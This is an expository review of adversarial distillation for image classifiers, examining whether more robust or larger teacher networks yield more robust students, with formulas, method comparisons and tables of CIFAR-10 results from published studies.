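# Does a more robust teacher produce a more robust student? Capacity gaps and teacher quality in adversarial distillation

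## Adversarial training, distillation and how they are combined

Adversarial distillation makes a small neural network, called the student, resistant to deliberate attack by training it to copy a larger network, called the teacher, that is already resistant. Engineers want such students because phones, cars and other devices with little memory cannot run the large networks that withstand attacks best. Experiments only partly support the expectation that a student will be more robust if the teacher it copies is more robust.

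Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million parameters, using Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), and changed only the teacher. One teacher classified 73.71% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and its student scored 44.07%. Another teacher scored only 56.94%, but its student reached 52.21%. A ResNet-18 trained without a teacher, using an established method called TRADES, averaged 46.46%, so the student of the more robust teacher did worse than a student with no teacher. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain this, because that teacher's students averaged 44.42% over three runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

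The two teachers differ in size and training as well as robustness. The first has 366 million parameters and the second 46 million, and different research groups trained them with different recipes. Researchers first suspected size. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that student robustness rose and then fell as teachers grew. They called this pattern robust saturation and attributed it to teachers becoming too complex for the student to learn from.

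### Adversarial examples and how to measure robustness

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Formally, suppose the network correctly assigns an image $x$ to class $c$. Another valid image $z$ is an adversarial example if its distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, and the network's highest score at $z$ belongs to a class other than $c$. Most studies of adversarial distillation measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) and set $\epsilon$ to 8/255. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, each colour value can then change by up to 8, about 3% of the range, and a person still sees the same picture.

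Attackers find such images by following gradients. Training a network means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is; an attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise that loss. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

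$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $y$ is the true label and $L$ is the loss. Each step changes every pixel value by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back within the budget if it falls outside. An attack during training typically takes ten steps of 2/255, while PGD-20, a common test, takes twenty steps.

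Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a named attack, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true class. When a network puts nearly all its probability there, the gradient shrinks towards zero and gives the attack no useful direction. On one published model, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the same attack work.

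To address this, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the network's decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, with 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. AutoAttack is the closest thing the field has to a standard test, but its score is still an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack might break more images.

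### The images, the networks and the RobustBench list

Nearly all the evidence on image classifiers comes from three datasets of small photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as airplane and cat, with 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels. Robustness is much harder to achieve with more classes. In Lee and Chung's experiments, TRADES gave ResNet-18 an AutoAttack accuracy of 46.46% on CIFAR-10 and 22.32% on CIFAR-100, and gave a close variant of the network 13.33% on Tiny-ImageNet. Gains in percentage points are therefore not directly comparable across the datasets.

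The usual students are ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, and MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. The usual teachers are Wide ResNets, which are named by depth and then width, so WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and ten times the channels of the base design. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) reports that a WRN-34-10 teacher has 20 times the parameters of a MobileNetV2 student and performs 70 times as many multiply-add operations.

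Many teachers come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks robust networks by their AutoAttack accuracy. Larger networks do not always rank higher. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Lee and Chung took from the leaderboard, a WRN-28-10 with 36 million parameters scores 67.73%, while a WRN-70-16 with 267 million scores 65.87%. Testing larger teachers is therefore different from testing more robust ones, although the literature often conflates the two.

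### Adversarial training, and why small networks gain less from it

The standard defence is to train on the attacks themselves. Mądry and colleagues state adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation looks for the change $\delta$, within the budget, that most raises the loss on a given image. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. PGD approximately solves the inner problem, and does so afresh for each batch of images because the attack has to match the current network. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, but Mądry and colleagues had experimental grounds for trusting it. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around a single image, the final losses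 clustered tightly, with no outliers.

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, splits the loss in two:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(y, f(x)) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x) \parallel f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The second is a distance between the network's output $f(x)$ on that image and its output on the attacked version, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and stability. TRADES is the baseline that a distillation method has to beat, since using a teacher adds computation that is wasted if the results are no better.

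Both methods work better on larger networks. When Zi and colleagues trained networks of three sizes with TRADES on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.08% for WRN-34-10, 49.23% for ResNet-18 and 47.17% for MobileNetV2. Mądry and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A network can classify clean images with a boundary that passes between the data points, but to classify them robustly it must keep the whole box of permitted changes around each point on the correct side. This can require a far more complicated boundary, which a network with few parameters may be unable to represent.

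### Soft labels, entropy and temperature

The hard labels in a data set assign probability 1 to a single class, such as "cat" for a picture of a cat. A teacher provides soft labels, which are its probabilities for all the classes. These contain information that the hard label lacks, such as that the picture looks much more like a dog than like a truck.

The amount of information in soft labels depends on how the teacher spreads its probability across the classes. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures this spread. Suppose one teacher sees a CIFAR-10 image of a cat and assigns 0.60 to cat, 0.20 to dog and 0.025 to each of the other eight classes, which gives an entropy of 1.37. A more confident teacher assigns 0.991 to cat and 0.001 to each of the other nine classes, which gives an entropy of 0.07. A hard label has entropy 0, and a perfectly even spread over ten classes has the maximum,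 $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another: $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$. It is zero when the two agree. (Lee and Chung put the teacher's output first; Zi and colleagues put the student's first.) Suppose a student under attack mistakes the same cat for a dog, giving 0.30 to cat, 0.50 to dog and 0.025 to each of the other classes. Its divergence from the first teacher is 0.23 and from the second 1.15, while its cross-entropy against the hard label is 1.20. The confident teacher's soft label is almost a hard label, so the student gains almost nothing over training on the hard label itself.

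Temperature is the usual means of softening a label. The raw scores of a network, its logits, become probabilities through the softmax function, and dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$ above 1 beforehand evens the probabilities out. At $\tau = 2$ the confident teacher's 0.991 falls to 0.78 and its entropy rises from 0.07 to 1.02. Ordinary distillation, in the form that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean proposed in 2015, mixes both kinds of label:

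$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, S(x)) + \alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^{\tau}(x) \parallel S^{\tau}(x)\big),$$

where $S$ is the student, $T$ the teacher and $\alpha$ the weight on copying. The factor $\tau^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients that softened outputs produce. Zi and colleagues, however, fix the temperature at 1, having found no further need for it with a robust teacher. In RSLAD, then, whatever confidence the teacher has goes to the student undiluted.

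Distillation on clean images alone can transfer some robustness, but unreliably. Goldblum and colleagues distilled a robust ResNet-18, with 44.46% accuracy under PGD-20, into a MobileNetV2 using only clean CIFAR-10 images, and the student kept 38.21%. Two WRN-34-10 teachers were more robust than the ResNet-18 but produced less robust students. The one with 56.61% gave the same MobileNetV2 student 21.69%, and the one with 45.75% gave it 5.46%. When they included attacked images in the student's training, the ResNet-18's student reached 50.22%, higher than its teacher.

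### One step of adversarial distillation

Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) trains the student in batches of images, usually 128 at a time, and later methods follow the same basic procedure. Each training step first attacks the student, running ten steps of PGD on each image against the student's current parameters to find a change $\delta$. The teacher, whose parameters stay frozen, then provides a soft label for each image. Finally, the training step computes the divergence between the teacher's soft label and the student's output on the attacked image, and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce it. The next batch requires a new attack against the updated student. The attack accounts for most of the computation, since it takes ten forward and backward passes through the student for every one that updates its parameters.

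The methods differ in the loss that the attack maximises, the loss that training minimises, and the image that the teacher receives. Besides ARD and RSLAD, three others recur in the experiments. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021) introduced Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD). *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues) introduced AdaAD. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2023) introduced the Indirect Gradient Distillation Module (IGDM), which is added to other methods.

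| Method | Inner loss (the attack maximises it) | Outer loss (training minimises it) | Image given to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | $\mathrm{CE}(y, S(x+\delta))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x) \parallel S(x+\delta))$ | clean |
| RSLAD | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x) \parallel S(x+\delta))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x) \parallel S(x+\delta))$ | clean |
| IAD | $\mathrm{CE}(y, S(x+\delta))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x) \parallel S(x+\delta)) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x) \parallel S(x+\delta))$ | clean for the soft label, attacked for the weight $w$ |
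| AdaAD | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x+\delta) \parallel S(x+\delta))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x+\delta) \parallel S(x+\delta))$ | attacked |
| IGDM, added to AdaAD | as AdaAD | AdaAD's loss $+\; a\,D\big(T(x+\delta)-T(x-\delta),\; S(x+\delta)-S(x-\delta)\big)$ | attacked, with $\delta$ added and with $\delta$ subtracted |

ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD can also include a loss term for the clean image, weighted by $1-\alpha$. This term is the cross-entropy with the true label in ARD and the divergence from the teacher in the other two. According to Lee and Chung, earlier work set that weight to zero in practice because the term reduced robustness more than it improved clean accuracy.

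As the last column shows, ARD and RSLAD never query the teacher on an attacked image. Its AutoAttack score therefore measures behaviour that these two methods do not use, and the teacher's robustness can affect the student only through how the teacher distributes probability across the classes on clean images. Zi and colleagues showed that this distribution matters by running RSLAD on CIFAR-10 with three sources of soft labels for a ResNet-18 student. The student reached 51.49% accuracy under AutoAttack with labels from an adversarially trained WRN-34-10, but only 42.87% with labels from a teacher with ordinary training, which put most of their probability on the true class. Plain label smoothing, a fixed formula that shifts a little probability to the wrong classes and involves no teacher, gave 47.88%.

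AdaAD uses the teacher in the attack itself, searching for the point within the budget where student and teacher disagree most, which need not be a point that fools the student. Huang and colleagues argue that a fixed target, hard or soft, trains the student to give the same answer throughout the box around each image, and that this over-smoothing reduces accuracy, whereas a teacher queried at the attacked point can give answers that vary within the box. AdaAD takes more computation because every step of the attack also needs a backward pass through the large teacher. Lee and colleagues compared attacks with and without the teacher on CIFAR-100, using a WRN-28-10 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. With the teacher in the attack, an epoch (one pass through the training images) took 10.6 minutes and AutoAttack accuracy was 28.06%. Without it, an epoch took 2.3 minutes and accuracy was 25.62%.

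IAD sits between the two. Zhu and colleagues noticed that a teacher's accuracy on the student's adversarial examples falls as the student trains, because a more robust student yields harder examples, of a kind absent from the teacher's own training. Their weight $w$ is the teacher's probability for the true class on the attacked image, raised to a power $\beta$. The lower $w$ is, the more the student's own clean output counts as a target. The correction is small at their setting of $\beta = 0.1$, where a teacher probability of 0.5 gives the student's own output a weight of 0.07 and a probability of 0.01 gives it 0.37. Zi and colleagues print the IAD loss with $w$ on the teacher term too, but Zhu and colleagues leave that term at full weight in the version that builds on ARD.

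IGDM adds a loss term that trains the student to match the teacher's input gradients. Over distances as short as the budget, an adversarially trained network is close to linear. Lee and colleagues found that a linear approximation missed between 1.2% and 1.6% of the output for three robust teachers. The difference $f(x+\delta)-f(x-\delta)$ is therefore roughly twice the input gradient multiplied by $\delta$. In the table, $D$ measures how much the student and teacher disagree on this difference, and $a$ is its weight. If they agree for many values of $\delta$, their outputs respond to small changes in the image in nearly the same way, and this doesn't require computing the teacher's gradient.

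### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Adversarial training is much more prone than ordinary training to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images stops rising partway through training and begins to fall, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps climbing. This tends to start when the learning rate, the size of the parameter updates, drops on schedule. Lee and Chung train for 200 epochs, cut the rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, and typically see test robustness peak between epochs 100 and 110. They measure the overfitting as the best PGD-20 test accuracy during training minus the accuracy at the end.

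A paper can therefore report two accuracies for the same run, that of the best saved copy of the network, or checkpoint, and that of the last. Zi and colleagues report both. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training of ResNet-18 scores 45.83% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 43.64% at its last, whereas RSLAD with a WRN-34-10 teacher drops only from 51.49% to 51.32%. The choice of checkpoint can also reverse a ranking. With MobileNetV2 as the student, IAD scores slightly higher than ARD at the best checkpoint (48.40% to 48.34%) but lower at the last (46.98% to 48.01%), where it also falls just below TRADES (47.17%). A teacher whose students overfit late in training will look much more harmful in a study that reports last checkpoints than in one that reports the best.

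## Experiments that vary the size of the teacher

Zi and colleagues attributed robust saturation to teachers that are too complex for the student, an idea taken from ordinary distillation, which involves no adversarial attacks. Researchers in that field call the difference between what the teacher and the student can represent the capacity gap, and usually approximate it by the difference in size. Early evidence for the idea was mixed, and later experiments changed the meaning of "capacity gap".

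### The capacity gap in ordinary distillation

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, kept the student fixed and varied the teacher's width. Their smallest CIFAR-10 student, WRN-16-1, had 0.17 million parameters and misclassified 8.75% of test images when trained without a teacher. They trained it five times with each of six teachers.

| Teacher | Parameters (millions) | Teacher error (%) | Student error (%), mean and standard deviation |
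|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-16-1 | 0.17 | 8.75 | 8.18 ± 0.25 |
| WRN-16-2 | 0.69 | 6.27 | 7.61 ± 0.22 |
| WRN-16-3 | 1.55 | 5.34 | 7.68 ± 0.26 |
| WRN-16-4 | 2.74 | 4.96 | 7.73 ± 0.19 |
| WRN-16-6 | 6.17 | 4.53 | 7.93 ± 0.07 |
| WRN-16-8 | 10.96 | 4.41 | 8.03 ± 0.14 |

Every teacher helped, but the best one was only four times the size of the student. The student did 0.42 points worse with the largest teacher than with the best one, a gap of about twice the typical standard deviation. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a ResNet-18 student did worse with any teacher than without one. Its error was 30.24% alone, 30.57% with a ResNet-18 teacher, 30.79% with a ResNet-34 and 30.95% with a ResNet-50.

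Cho and Hariharan considered whether the larger teachers were simply too confident, so that their soft labels carried little more than the hard label. They raised the temperature to 20 on ImageNet, and the larger teachers still gave the worse students. They concluded that a small student cannot copy a large teacher, and pointed out that the two networks' predictions disagreed more often as the teacher grew. On test images this is true: WRN-16-1 disagreed with a WRN-16-3 teacher on 6.32% of images and with a WRN-16-8 teacher on 7.01%. But a lack of capacity ought to show most clearly on the training images, and there the disagreement was 1.70% and 1.69%. This student fitted the large teacher as well as the smaller one and then generalised less well. (A deeper student, WRN-28-1, did disagree slightly more with its largest teacher on training images, 0.31% against 0.23%.)

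Cho and Hariharan's remedy is also hard to explain by the teacher's size. They stopped training the WRN-16-8 teacher, the largest in the series, after 65 epochs instead of 200. This raised the teacher's error from 4.41% to 5.27% but lowered its student's error from 8.03% to 7.48%, which is lower than with any fully trained teacher in the table. They still regard this as a capacity effect, because there is some evidence that a large network behaves like a small one after a few epochs. If they are right, the number of parameters is a poor measure of capacity.

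Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, found the same rise and fall with a student with two convolutional layers and teachers with four to ten. They noted that as a teacher grows, its predictions get better, its behaviour gets harder for the student to imitate, and its labels get less soft. Only the difficulty of imitation is a capacity gap in the strict sense.

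Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed a teacher assistant, a network of intermediate size that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. On CIFAR-10, the two-layer student scored 70.16% alone, 72.57% when it learned directly from a ten-layer teacher, and 73.51% through a four-layer assistant. In four other comparisons, across three datasets, the assistant improved on direct teaching by 0.33 to 0.76 points. Each accuracy is the best test result from 120 trials of different settings, with no error bars, so the smaller gains may be luck. Cho and Hariharan tried the same three-step chain on CIFAR-10 and found no benefit. The student's error was 7.99% through the intermediate network, 8.03% directly from the large one, and 7.68% when the intermediate network had not learned from the large one. Even where an assistant does help, the reason could be its softer labels, as Mirzadeh and colleagues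 acknowledge.

Later work further weakened the capacity explanation. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues enlarged the student instead of the teacher. Their students copied ensembles of ResNets on CIFAR-100, and doubling a student's depth raised its agreement with the teacher on test images by only 2% to 3%. They argue that the effect would have been much larger if capacity were the main obstacle. In *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024), Li, Fan and colleagues trace the problem to the teacher's labels. Large and small teachers broadly agree about which classes resemble each other, but a large teacher gives the wrong classes more nearly equal probabilities. Exaggerating the differences between those probabilities made large teachers useful again without changing the size of either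 network.

### Scaling laws for distillation

The best-controlled evidence comes from language models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. In one group of experiments, they held the student fixed and varied both the teacher's size and the amount of text it had trained on. Teachers of different sizes with the same cross-entropy on held-out text produced equally good students by the same measure, so a teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's own cross-entropy.

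A capacity gap nevertheless appeared. As teachers improved, students improved up to a point and then got worse. The law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results describes this as

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde{L}_S}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}.$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the cross-entropies of student and teacher, and $\tilde{L}_S$ is the cross-entropy the student would reach by training on the same amount of text without a teacher. $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters and $D_S$ the number of tokens it trains on. The remaining letters are positive constants estimated from the data. The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect copying. As the teacher improves, $L_T$ falls, but the penalty grows because both factors that contain $L_T$ increase.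 The student does best where these two changes balance. More parameters or more training text reduce the penalty, so the student does best with a better teacher. The law predicts student cross-entropy to within about 1%.

Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap is one of learning capacity, which covers both the functions a network can represent and how well its training finds them. A difference in size is a special case. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) infer from this that the best teacher depends on the student's training length and size. An undertrained student can therefore look like one with too few parameters. Busbridge and colleagues caution that they studied only language models, and none of their models were tested under attack.

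### Robust teachers of two sizes

In the clean-image experiments of Goldblum and colleagues, a MobileNetV2 student kept most of the robustness of a ResNet-18 teacher but little of that of two larger, more robust WRN-34-10 teachers. Two details suggest that a capacity gap does not explain this difference. First, the size of the student mattered little with the ResNet-18 teacher. A ResNet-18 student had 40.13% accuracy under PGD-20, and MobileNetV2, with a fifth of the parameters, had 38.21%. Second, the student that lost the most robustness classified 92.49% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.41% for its WRN-34-10 teacher. Small changes to the image easily broke the student's way of classifying, but distillation on clean images alone does not penalise this weakness.

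Transfer from clean images almost vanished on CIFAR-100. A WRN teacher with 28.36% robust accuracy gave a MobileNetV2 student 1.30%.

Adding attacks to the student's training, as ARD does, removed nearly all the difference between students of the robust teachers. The table gives accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 for MobileNetV2 students. The same network reaches 46.90% with adversarial training and no teacher.

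| Teacher | Teacher (%) | Student, clean images only (%) | Student, with attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.61 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 44.46 | 38.21 | 50.22 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 56.61 | 21.69 | 50.42 |

A teacher with no robustness harmed its student, which scored below the 46.90% baseline. Among robust teachers, an extra 12 points of robustness raised the student's score by only 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, the student of the WRN teacher that had earlier transferred almost nothing reached 27.64%, against 22.80% for adversarial training alone. The teacher did not need to be large, since when Goldblum and colleagues used the adversarially trained ResNet-18 to teach another ResNet-18, the student reached 51.21%, nearly 7 points more than its teacher. These are PGD-20 figures without error bars, and AutoAttack would probably lower them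 all.

### The origin of robust saturation

Zi and colleagues reported a clear benefit from distillation before comparing teachers. On CIFAR-10, RSLAD with a WRN-34-10 teacher improved accuracy under AutoAttack over TRADES alone by 2.26 points for a ResNet-18 student and 3 points for MobileNetV2. On CIFAR-100, a WRN-70-16 teacher with 30.03% robust accuracy raised ResNet-18's from 23.94% to 26.70%.

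Part of RSLAD's advantage came from longer training, since it ran for 300 epochs and TRADES for 100. When Zi and colleagues trained TRADES for 300 epochs, its best checkpoint on CIFAR-10 rose to 49.50%, 2 points behind RSLAD. Its last checkpoint fell to 47.59%, nearly 4 points behind.

They then trained the same ResNet-18 student with six teachers of increasing size. All figures are AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10.

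| Teacher | Who trained the teacher | Teacher (%) | Student, best checkpoint (%) | Student, last checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zi and colleagues, TRADES | 49.23 | 50.75 | 50.65 |
| ResNet-34 | Zi and colleagues, TRADES | 50.46 | 50.64 | 50.61 |
| ResNet-50 | Zi and colleagues, TRADES | 50.47 | 50.80 | 50.29 |
| WRN-34-10 | Zi and colleagues, TRADES | 53.08 | 51.49 | 51.32 |
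| WRN-34-20 | Gowal and colleagues | 56.86 | 50.49 | 50.50 |
| WRN-70-16 | Gowal and colleagues | 57.20 | 50.27 | 50.04 |

Student robustness peaks with the WRN-34-10 teacher and then declines even though the teachers keep improving, a pattern called robust saturation. With the three smallest teachers, the student is more robust than its teacher, even when the two have the same architecture. Zi and colleagues call this robust underfitting. They infer that adversarial training leaves some of a small network's potential unused, and that a second round, with the first network as teacher, recovers part of it. A little of this gain comes from training the students for longer, because 300 epochs of TRADES would have brought the ResNet-18 teacher to 49.50%.

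The saturation is milder than later accounts imply. Teacher robustness varies by 8 points across the series, and student robustness by 1.22. Without the WRN-34-10 row, all the students are within about half a point of each other, so the peak depends on a single student. All six students are more robust than the same network trained with TRADES, even when that training lasts 300 epochs. This differs from the case at the start of Lee and Chung's comparison, where a student with a very robust teacher did worse than one with no teacher.

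The decline also depends on the attack. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the students of WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20 score almost the same, 55.94% and 55.85%. They differ by a point or more only under CW, which uses a different loss, and AutoAttack.

### A repetition with shorter training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *MMARD* confirming robust saturation in what they call a toy experiment. They trained ResNet-18 students for 50 epochs with four teachers, using ARD, RSLAD and their own method, MMARD. Like AdaAD, MMARD gives the teacher the attacked image. It also adds a loss term that compares how the teacher's and student's outputs shift between the clean and the attacked image, relative to the true label. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10.

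| Teacher | Teacher (%) | ARD student (%) | RSLAD student (%) | MMARD student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.53 | 43.26 | 45.46 | 47.02 |
| WRN-34-10 | 53.08 | 44.73 | 46.45 | 47.76 |
| WRN-34-20 | 53.26 | 40.63 | 42.66 | 47.13 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.48 | 39.25 | 40.14 | 47.43 |

The middle two rows come closest in this literature to testing size at constant robustness. The teachers' AutoAttack scores differ by only 0.18 points, but one network is twice as wide as the other, and its RSLAD student is 3.79 points worse. The scaling law for language models suggests that equally good teachers should produce equally good students, so either size itself matters here or AutoAttack accuracy doesn't fully measure how good a robust teacher is. It's impossible to tell which from this comparison, because the teachers also differ in other ways. The wider one classifies 88.70% of clean images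 correctly and the narrower one 84.92%. They also come from different sources. Wang and colleagues took the wider network from RobustBench, and the narrower one is the TRADES network that Zi and colleagues used.

Fifty epochs is also a short training run. With the same WRN-34-10 teacher, RSLAD reached 51.49% robust accuracy after 300 epochs in Zi and colleagues' experiment, but 46.45% after 50 epochs here. Switching to a WRN-70-16 teacher lowered the student's robust accuracy by 1.22 points in the 300-epoch experiment and by 6.31 points in the 50-epoch one. The two experiments may have used different WRN-70-16 networks, though the networks are almost equally robust. Still, the simplest reading is that a student learns more slowly from the large teacher and that longer training closes most of the gap. Clean accuracy fits this reading, since the WRN-70-16 teacher's student had 75.25% after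 50 epochs and its counterpart had 82.96% after 300.

The MMARD results are hard to reconcile with the capacity gap, the explanation that Wang and colleagues give. Students trained with MMARD have nearly the same robustness whichever teacher is used, between 47.02% and 47.76%. The student is the same ResNet-18 throughout, so the 40.14% it reaches with RSLAD and the largest teacher can't be the limit of what it can represent. The student may still lack the capacity to match the particular target that RSLAD sets, a single fixed output for the whole box around each image. If so, the gap depends on the loss as well as on the two networks, and comparing the networks' sizes won't reveal it.

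### From size to capacity gap

Zi and colleagues' own series shows a more basic problem with inferring a capacity gap from these experiments. They trained the four smaller teachers themselves with TRADES but took the two largest from Sven Gowal and colleagues, who used a different recipe. Student robustness falls exactly where the recipe changes, so the fall could come from the new recipe, the greater size or both. Among the four teachers trained with the same recipe, the largest produced the best student, so the series contains no evidence of saturation within a single training method.

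The recipe could matter because Gowal and colleagues' networks are also nearly 4 points more robust than the WRN-34-10 and may be more or less confident on the training images. Confidence is the main alternative to size as an explanation. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), more recent work attributes the harm from very strong teachers to overfitting by the student. Teachers of similar size can also produce very different students, and Lee and Chung found no consistent trend when they sorted their results by teacher architecture.

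Chance may also explain the published peak, since Zi and colleagues report one figure per teacher and no error bars. Lee and Chung's three runs with a single teacher had a standard deviation of 0.34 points. If the runs of Zi and colleagues vary as much, the best and worst of six students with the same true robustness would differ by about 0.86 points on average, and by 1.22 points or more about one time in nine. This estimate is rough because it relies on three runs from another laboratory, but it is enough to show that the peak could be noise.

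A better experiment would follow the design of Busbridge and colleagues and train teachers of several sizes with one recipe on the same data, saving checkpoints throughout training. The experimenter could pick checkpoints of different sizes with equal AutoAttack accuracy, and checkpoints of one size with different accuracies. Adjusting the temperature could then equalize their average entropy without retraining. If larger teachers still produced worse students, size itself would be the cause.

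The student's size needs to vary too, but Zi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues keep it fixed in their series. A capacity gap implies that a larger student should benefit from a larger teacher, so a WRN-34-10 student should peak with a larger teacher than a ResNet-18 does, or keep improving throughout the series. Training the small student for several different lengths of time would show whether it lacks the capacity to learn from the larger teachers or only needs more training.

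Recording the divergence between teacher and student on attacked training images and on attacked test images would also help. A student without enough capacity will copy its teacher badly on both, whereas one that overfits will copy it well only on the training images. Zi and colleagues report only accuracies for their series of teachers. Five runs per teacher would probably be enough to confirm or rule out a fall of one point. With a standard deviation of 0.34 points, the standard error of the difference between two teachers' students would be about 0.2 points.

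## Comparisons of many published robust teachers

Training several robust teachers of different sizes with one recipe takes a lot of compute, so researchers have mostly taken finished networks from RobustBench and distilled from each in turn. They can't control how these teachers were trained, but the teachers vary enough for researchers to check whether a teacher's robustness or size predicts how robust its students will be.

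### Fifteen teachers and six methods

The largest comparison with a full table of results is by Lee and Chung. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from each of 15 RobustBench teachers with six methods, for a total of 90 students. The methods are ARD, RSLAD, IAD, AdaAD, IGDM and Adversarial Knowledge Distillation (AKD). *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard, 2022) introduced AKD, which trains the student on its own adversarial examples, with a mixture of the teacher's output and the true label as the target.

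The table below lists nine of the 15 teachers. All accuracies are under AutoAttack, and the last column is the average accuracy of each teacher's six students. The third column comes from RobustBench and lists the images each teacher trained on beyond the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Synthetic images were produced by a generative model.

| Teacher | Parameters (millions) | Extra training images | Teacher (%) | Students, mean (%) |
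|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 366 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71 | 43.17 |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 | 300 million synthetic | 71.59 | 46.51 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 1 million synthetic | 64.20 | 50.20 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 | 100 million synthetic | 63.38 | 42.05 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 | about 6 million synthetic | 61.55 | 41.81 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 | real photographs | 59.53 | 48.50 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 13 | 100 million synthetic | 58.50 | 46.72 |
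| WRN-34-10 | 46 | none | 56.94 | 51.87 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 10 million synthetic | 55.54 | 45.37 |

The same ResNet-18 student reaches 46.46% with TRADES and no teacher. Every teacher is more robust than the best of the 90 students, which scores 53.45%, so no student does badly because its teacher was too weak. (For four of the 15 teachers, the printed mean differs from the average of the six printed results, by at most 0.34 points.)

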